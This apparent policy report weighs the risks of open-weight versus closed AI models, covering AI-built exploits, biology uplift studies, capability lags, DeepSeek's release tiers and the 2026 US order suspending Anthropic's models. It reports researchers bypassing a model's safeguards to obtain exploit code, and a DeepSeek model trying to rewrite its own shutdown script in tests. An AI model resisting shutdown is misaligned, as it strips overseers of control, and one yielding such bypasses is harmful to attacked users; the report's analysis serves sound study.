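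*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26. Visiting a web page would have been enough to expose the files on a user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the quickest attempt took 12.

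The $1,000 excludes most of the project's cost. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that. A criminal group that earns millions from ransoms could afford it. The researchers also spent around $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome browser and failed. Their attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on an additional, unpublished flaw, which they reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27, so the next attempt should be harder.

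A closed model could already do similar work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that the company's publicly available models could also build some when their safeguards were off. GLM-5.3 widened access to this ability because anyone could obtain the model, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to approved organisations.

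It is less clear that the published weights were to blame. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai, and none of those companies intervened. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. If Z.ai had kept the weights private and guarded its service equally badly, the result would have been the same. Publishing the weights matters because the model can then never be guarded better.

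Closed models have meanwhile improved, which gives some idea of what later open-weight models may do. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no weakness planted for the model to find, and its security was stronger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

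AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Because the safeguards were off, the result is a better guide to what anyone could do with an open-weight model of the same ability than to what OpenAI's customers can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber abilities, so such a model might appear around the middle of 2027 if that lag holds.

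A network with alert staff would be harder to break into. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, concludes that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. Few organisations have defences that strong, so a model that can defeat only ordinary defences would still threaten most of them.

### Novices in the biology laboratory

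The best evidence on biology compares people who have AI models with people who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult problems done on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use leading closed models of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who could not (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts, who had only the internet. The groups were small, though, with 10 people on the written tasks and 47 on the programming ones, and participants knew whether they had AI.

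Answering questions about viruses is very different from making one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a laboratory, working without human guidance on tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

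Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that little can be inferred about whether AI helped. The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

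Models produced a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks but an uncertain gain in the laboratory, which suggests that manual skill and experience were still a real barrier in 2025. Both studies could understate the present risk, because models have improved a great deal since and participants did not get the best out of the ones they had. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Neither study provides much evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and might use a model quite differently.

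Neither study compared open-weight models with closed ones. The safeguards on closed models seem to have made little difference in 2025, since 89.6% of participants in the on-screen study reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from those models. An equally capable open-weight model would therefore have added little risk. By mid-2026, according to CAISI's comparison, American models were blocking more of the sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 was, so an open-weight release could now add more risk than it would have a year earlier, even if the model were no more capable.

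### Recorded misuse

Several of the best-documented attacks involved closed models, so a ban on open-weight models would not have prevented them. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company disclosed in November 2025 also used Claude. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets. The fraudulent accounts that Chinese developers used to distil closed models show that a company's checks on its customers can fail on a large scale.

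Attackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that had been sent to Ukrainian officials and used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to generate its commands. The malware reached Qwen through a hosting service, which could have cut off its access. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to misuse GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. A consultant quoted there, speaking before GLM-5.3 was released, said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found was not very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

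Counting such cases would not show whether open or closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic knows about attacks run from its customers' accounts because it can read the requests. When a criminal runs a downloaded model on his own machine, no company sees the requests, and investigators may never learn that he used AI. Closed models would therefore dominate the public record even if criminals used both kinds equally. The record does show that a good deal of misuse continues when weights are restricted, and that a company hosting a model can cut an attack short once it notices it.

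### Attackers and defenders

Wide access also helps defenders, and in software the help can arrive quickly. A company can search its own code with the same model that an attacker would use, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, after which Mozilla, the browser's maker, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. In April 2026, with vetted access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and the company's improved techniques for directing them. Other defenders would need access to models to develop such techniques.

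A repair protects users only once they install it, however, and publishing it can alert attackers. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months because some users are slow to update. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build an attack. If a repair became public on a random day of the week and reached users in the next weekly update, an attack that took two days to build would be ready first about five times in seven. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. They do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

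Clem Delangue thinks open models favour defenders, though he has an interest in the answer because he runs Hugging Face, which profits from them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different organisations. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an emergency. A hospital may depend on old equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates, and finding more flaws in it faster would mostly help attackers.

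Biology is a harder case because vaccines take much longer to develop and deliver than software updates. The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but Britain authorised its first one almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer. AI may speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still take time. Protective equipment helps sooner, but only if enough of it is already in storage. Amodei's claim that attackers might move faster than defenders is therefore more convincing for pathogens than for software.

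Even a small rise in the chance of a biological attack could matter, because one success might kill many people. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills a million people is 0.1% a year, which means 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the figure Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks, it would add 400 expected deaths a year. Applying their full range gives anywhere from 260 fewer deaths a year to 1,620 more. These changes assume that help with a laboratory task translates fully into help with an attack, which nobody has shown.

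An attacker also has slow physical work to do, and other people can interrupt it. AI Frontiers points out that companies which synthesise genetic material can control access to what a weapon requires. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer consulted an open-weight or a closed model. If suppliers reliably did this, even a very knowledgeable open-weight model would be little help to someone who cannot make the material himself. If some suppliers do not check orders, a model's refusals become one of the few remaining barriers, and an attacker can remove those refusals if the weights are public.

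## How long does a restriction hold before open-weight models catch up?

Refusals and lists of approved users can keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. That release also ends an incumbent's exclusive access to the ability. Estimates from 2026 of how long this takes range from two to ten months, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers tested.

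### Measuring a lag

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and someone publishing open weights that match it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3, nobody had published a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

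The lag grows each day until the next open-weight release, so an estimate made just after a release is shorter than one made just before. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging over many days, as Epoch AI does, or by always measuring on the day of release. Raschka, who measured on release day, found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, which show no clear trend.

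Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up can range from no time to half a year or more, depending on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that open-weight model with several closed ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% |
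| Fixing reported faults in real software | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| Translating programs into another language | No | 41.7% | 60.7% |
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% |

Both models answered more than 90% of mathematics and science questions correctly, so a comparison based on those tests alone would show no lag. Harder tests do show a difference between them. For a similar reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one fixed set of tests to compare models from different years, since every test reflects the time when it was made.

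Developers can also tune a model to tests whose questions are public. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on CAISI's private test of program translation it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI observes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. An independent comparison of 17 tests in 2026 found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Part of that difference may come from how the models are hosted. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI ruled this out for its own result by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

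An open-weight model can lead on a single test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios noted that this was better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI combined several cyber tests and placed the same model six to seven months behind.

Extrapolating from one measure is even riskier. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a trend line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index that reached zero on December 3, 2026. He then repeated the exercise for 18 separate tests and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's count of the lag, on a related index from the same company, was 93 days.

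All of these methods miss part of the lag because developers have models they haven't released. A developer may have a model for months before selling it, and may never sell its best one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June 2026, but notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, a lag counted from release understates its staff's head start by three months. Outside defenders don't benefit from those months unless the company tells them what the model can do.

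### The estimates side by side

| Source and date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
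| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |

Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose from three months to four. The earlier figure has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI changed its calculation between the two estimates, so the rise does not show that the lag is growing.

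Epoch AI also reports the gap in points on its index, which seems inconsistent with the gap it reports in months. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about 7 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9), nearly twice the 4 months Epoch AI reports.

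Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model can therefore count as caught up while its score is still lower, as DeepSeek-V2 did under a similar rule in the October estimate, with 125 points to GPT-4's 126. When Epoch AI instead required a higher score, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six.

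The remaining month may mean very little. The 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year, which just includes a lag of six months. The conversion from points to months is also crude because companies improve their models in jumps. Anthropic gained 8 points on the index in about ten weeks, from 166 with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) to 174 with Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

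The better rule depends on the purpose. The four-month figure works fairly well for assessing misuse, because an attacker will hardly notice that a model is one point short of last winter's best model. Six months is the safer figure for a business deciding whether to leave a closed provider, since the business might wait until the alternative is clearly as good.

Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both came out before Raschka's December count. Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The length of that lead can't be measured until an open-weight model reaches 368, since every estimate in the table covers a gap that open-weight models have already closed.

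### Lags on cyberattacks

AISI's July estimate is based on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could manage to work that requires ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

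The second is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking through it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leader in cyber ability even when it was new. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

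The gap looked wider when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on the same network. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes also plotted K3 against the trend of leading American models over time, but they did not state the gap in months, and K3's position is uncertain because it rests on a single test. The network results and K3's poor results on the 41 software flaws suggest that open-weight models were furthest behind on the hardest attacks.

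That gap did not last long. AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. On December 8, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security, although neither model completed the hardest one. An open-weight model had matched the June frontier on these tests five months later. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held while the capabilities available to everyone have risen.

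### What a matching model costs to use

Open-weight models have usually been much cheaper than the closed models they match. At list prices, AISI's standard run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 $15.17 on separate tasks that both always solved. The price gap is smaller nearer the frontier. Mozilla found in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price.

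Few people can run the largest models themselves. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most users therefore need a hosting company, which can refuse them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. An attacker who wants to avoid hosting companies and cannot afford a server may therefore have to wait up to twice as long as the usual estimates suggest.

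### Chips, copying and money

Computing power explains less of the lag than might be expected. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, where the leading open-weight developers are based. They also find that new capacity doubles about every nine months. At that rate, China's sevenfold shortage is a little under three doublings, so Chinese models would be about two years behind if computing power alone determined their quality. The comparison is rough, since many companies share the American capacity and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, but it suggests that those developers make up much of the shortage in other ways.

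Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative because OpenAI does not publish it, but even a large error would leave a big difference. Developers who follow can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, and may also learn from the leader's published methods and outputs.

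Chip controls could still lengthen the lag. Nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would have caught up if they had had unlimited chips, and a chip shortage also limits how many customers they can serve.

Distillation is the most disputed cause. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported show that some developers copied on a large scale, but they don't show how many months this saved. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploiting software flaws. This would make sense if closed models refuse requests for exploits, because developers can't copy answers the models never give. By the same reasoning, a model open only to approved organisations is harder to distil, so restricting access could itself lengthen the lag.

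GLM-5.3 makes it doubtful that withholding cyberattack examples would work for long. Z.ai called the model's cyber abilities "emergent", a by-product of training it to write software. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and made every improvement in post-training, the stage after the initial training on a huge body of text. A lead in initial training, the most expensive stage, may therefore protect an incumbent less than the cost suggests. Z.ai may have distilled other models during post-training, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the company is very good at its work and has been building language models for longer than almost anyone.

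Z.ai also shows that a small developer can keep up. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, about the same as that of the small developer in the earlier example of compliance costs. Investors fund the spending that revenue doesn't cover. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by mid-July. If that funding stopped, the lag might grow without any government action.

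### Developers who delay or withhold

A lag ends only when a developer chooses to publish its model's weights, and Chinese developers have begun to hesitate. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, without releasing the weights, while publishing smaller models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August, and Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. That delay adds only about 7% to a lag of six or seven months, but it gave the partners early knowledge of what was coming, which is useful if they can act on it within two weeks.

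TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use and modify the model, but requires some businesses that host it for others to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. A criminal would ignore this clause, but it affects competition because the low prices of open-weight models depend partly on many companies being free to host them.

DeepSeek went further on December 3, when it published a 12-page policy on the risks of its models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company still intends to publish weights, but now requires separate approvals for offering a model as a service and for releasing it to download. The risks differ because published weights come without the provider's filters. The safety organisation Concordia AI had reported a week before the policy came out that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown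 script in 40% of tests without those filters, and in 12% with them.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek's policy is to test each model without filters for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek then compares the model with what others have already released.

| Tier | The model's ability in an area | Condition for publishing weights |
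|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | As for L2, plus evidence of an ample margin below DeepSeek's limits on risk |

A DeepSeek model can shorten the lag only by beating the best open-weight model, and any release that does this in one of these areas now needs the committee's approval. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own departments, including management, safety, legal and product, and may invite outside experts. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

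The policy also depends on what competitors do. Suppose DeepSeek holds back an L2 model in March and Moonshot publishes a stronger one in April. DeepSeek's model would then fall into L1, and the company could release it after ordinary tests. This is reasonable if the only concern is marginal risk, since the stronger model is already available. But it means the least cautious developer largely determines how long the lag lasts.

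### What a few months are worth

Supporters of restriction see the lag as time to prepare. Six months allows about 26 weekly browser updates, which is enough to fix many flaws if the developers have a model that can find them. It does little for a hospital whose equipment no longer receives updates. The lag is also less useful for biological defense, because even the Covid-19 vaccines took longer to arrive than any estimate of it. However, none of those estimates measured help with biological weapons, so the lag there could be longer or shorter.

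For critics, the lag limits how long an incumbent can sell an ability before a downloadable model competes with it. Customers satisfied with last spring's best models can already switch to an open-weight model and pay less. Anthropic still gained a larger share of business spending while open-weight models were only months behind, because customers kept paying for the newest models.

A short lag weakens a restriction's protection more than it weakens the incumbent's monopoly. The incumbent's commercial advantage depends on being ahead, and each new model renews it. The danger from a model depends mainly on what it can do to the systems people have, and an attack that works on an unpatched computer works just as well when it comes from a six-month-old model.

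The effect also depends on the type of restriction. Measures that slow developers, such as chip controls, lengthen both the protection and the monopoly if they work. A US ban on using Chinese open-weight models would lengthen the lag for Americans who obey the law, but not for criminals or foreign states. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A ban in force that day would have nearly doubled the lag for law-abiding Americans.

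## What happened when access to the strongest models was limited in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic began choosing who could use its strongest model, to give defenders time to prepare. In June, the US government imposed a much less selective restriction on the company, and the public lost all access for 18 days.

### One model in two versions

On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and gave about 50 organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release because it was so good at attacking software. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, names eleven of these partners. Ten are large companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Cisco, and the other is the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software.

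Anthropic announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join Project Glasswing once they met the company's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

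A week later Anthropic released its next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards, went on sale to everyone, while only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

The public release came surprisingly soon after June 2, when Anthropic said its safeguards were not yet good enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Anthropic was probably willing to release Fable because the public couldn't use most of the security skills that had led it to withhold the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless security requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. A small company that wanted to search its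 own code for security flaws with a model this strong still had to wait.

| From (2026) | Mythos, with fewer safeguards | Fable, with full safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 partners (Mythos Preview) | Not yet released |
| June 9 | A small number of partners (Mythos 5) | Everyone |
| June 12 | No customers (Mythos 5) | No customers |
| June 26 | More than 100 US organisations | No customers |
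| July 1 | Those US organisations, with others to follow | Everyone |
| October 6 | Security professionals approved for one of three tiers | Everyone, with most security work blocked |
| November 9 | Approved security and biomedical organisations | Everyone, with security and biology safeguards |

### The order of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the release. It required Anthropic, effective immediately, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

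Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the Commerce Department sends these letters fairly often, usually to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

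The department had never applied either rule in this way. It had previously tried to control model weights, but not a model as such. It also now treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although its officials had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner's use of cloud software is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. Although the regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreign person.

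Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no specific details. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

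The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude. Its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had a large financial stake in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it.

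If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown did not deny Chinese and Russian intelligence any ability Amazon had shown in Fable, because they could download Kimi K2.7, which can do the same things. Officials may have feared that a small breach three days after release was the start of a large one, since Fable has all of Mythos's abilities behind its filters and Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. That concern would justify longer testing before release, but the same reasoning would apply to every company with a comparable model.

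### How the order ended

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the order's legal basis, the evidence behind it and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem before the order arrived.

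On June 23 an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. The California company makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "existential". Mayer Brown adds that Legion accused the department of exceeding its legal authority. Anthropic did not join the suit, which was still pending when the department withdrew the order a week later.

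Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Lutnick first granted a partial exemption on June 26, which let more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. It covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not restore access to Fable. For the next few days, large institutions could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable, the safer version. Officials may reasonably worry less about a model's safeguards when they know exactly who will use it, but the exemption favoured organisations big enough to be on the list.

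OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, after the White House asked it to release the model in stages. Quartz (2026) reports that the company began with 20 partners, whom the government approved "customer by customer". OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, did not name them. The company wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from developers and defenders. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI describes its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI had seen a rival lose its best products two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been an obvious risk.

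Anthropic confirmed that the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises the terms in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could impose the restrictions again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

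Anthropic says it also promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing capacity for testing. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The June 2 executive order had made early government access voluntary, but by the end of the month, a company that declined to provide it had reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

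### Access in late 2026

Anthropic has since opened Mythos to more people. In August it made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its code-scanning product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it replaced its earlier schemes with a programme of three access tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Security professionals can now apply for the tier that suits their work, and Glasswing's members move to the one called Specialized Access.

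Anthropic continued the two-version arrangement with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), released on November 9. Biomedical organisations can also apply for Mythos. On November 30, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

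OpenAI similarly offers approved security teams a version of GPT-5.5 through Trusted Access for Cyber. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams*, this version is no more capable than the ordinary one but refuses less security work. Both companies now restrict particular abilities more than whole models, so the restrictions mainly hinder defenders without approval.

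### What the partners found and fixed

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic reports that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of them. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before.

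Anthropic gives no total for the flaws the partners repaired, but it reports that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of fixes and that Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster. Anthropic withholds most details until users have had time to update, which is standard industry practice. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders must therefore trust the company.

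More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. By May 22, maintainers had fixed few of the flaws Anthropic rated as serious.

| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some unchecked, at their request) | 530 |
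| Repaired | 75 |

Anthropic knew of fixes for only 75 of the 530 reported flaws (14%). It expected more soon, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it may have missed fixes that nobody announced. But it admitted that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers, some of whom asked it to send reports more slowly.

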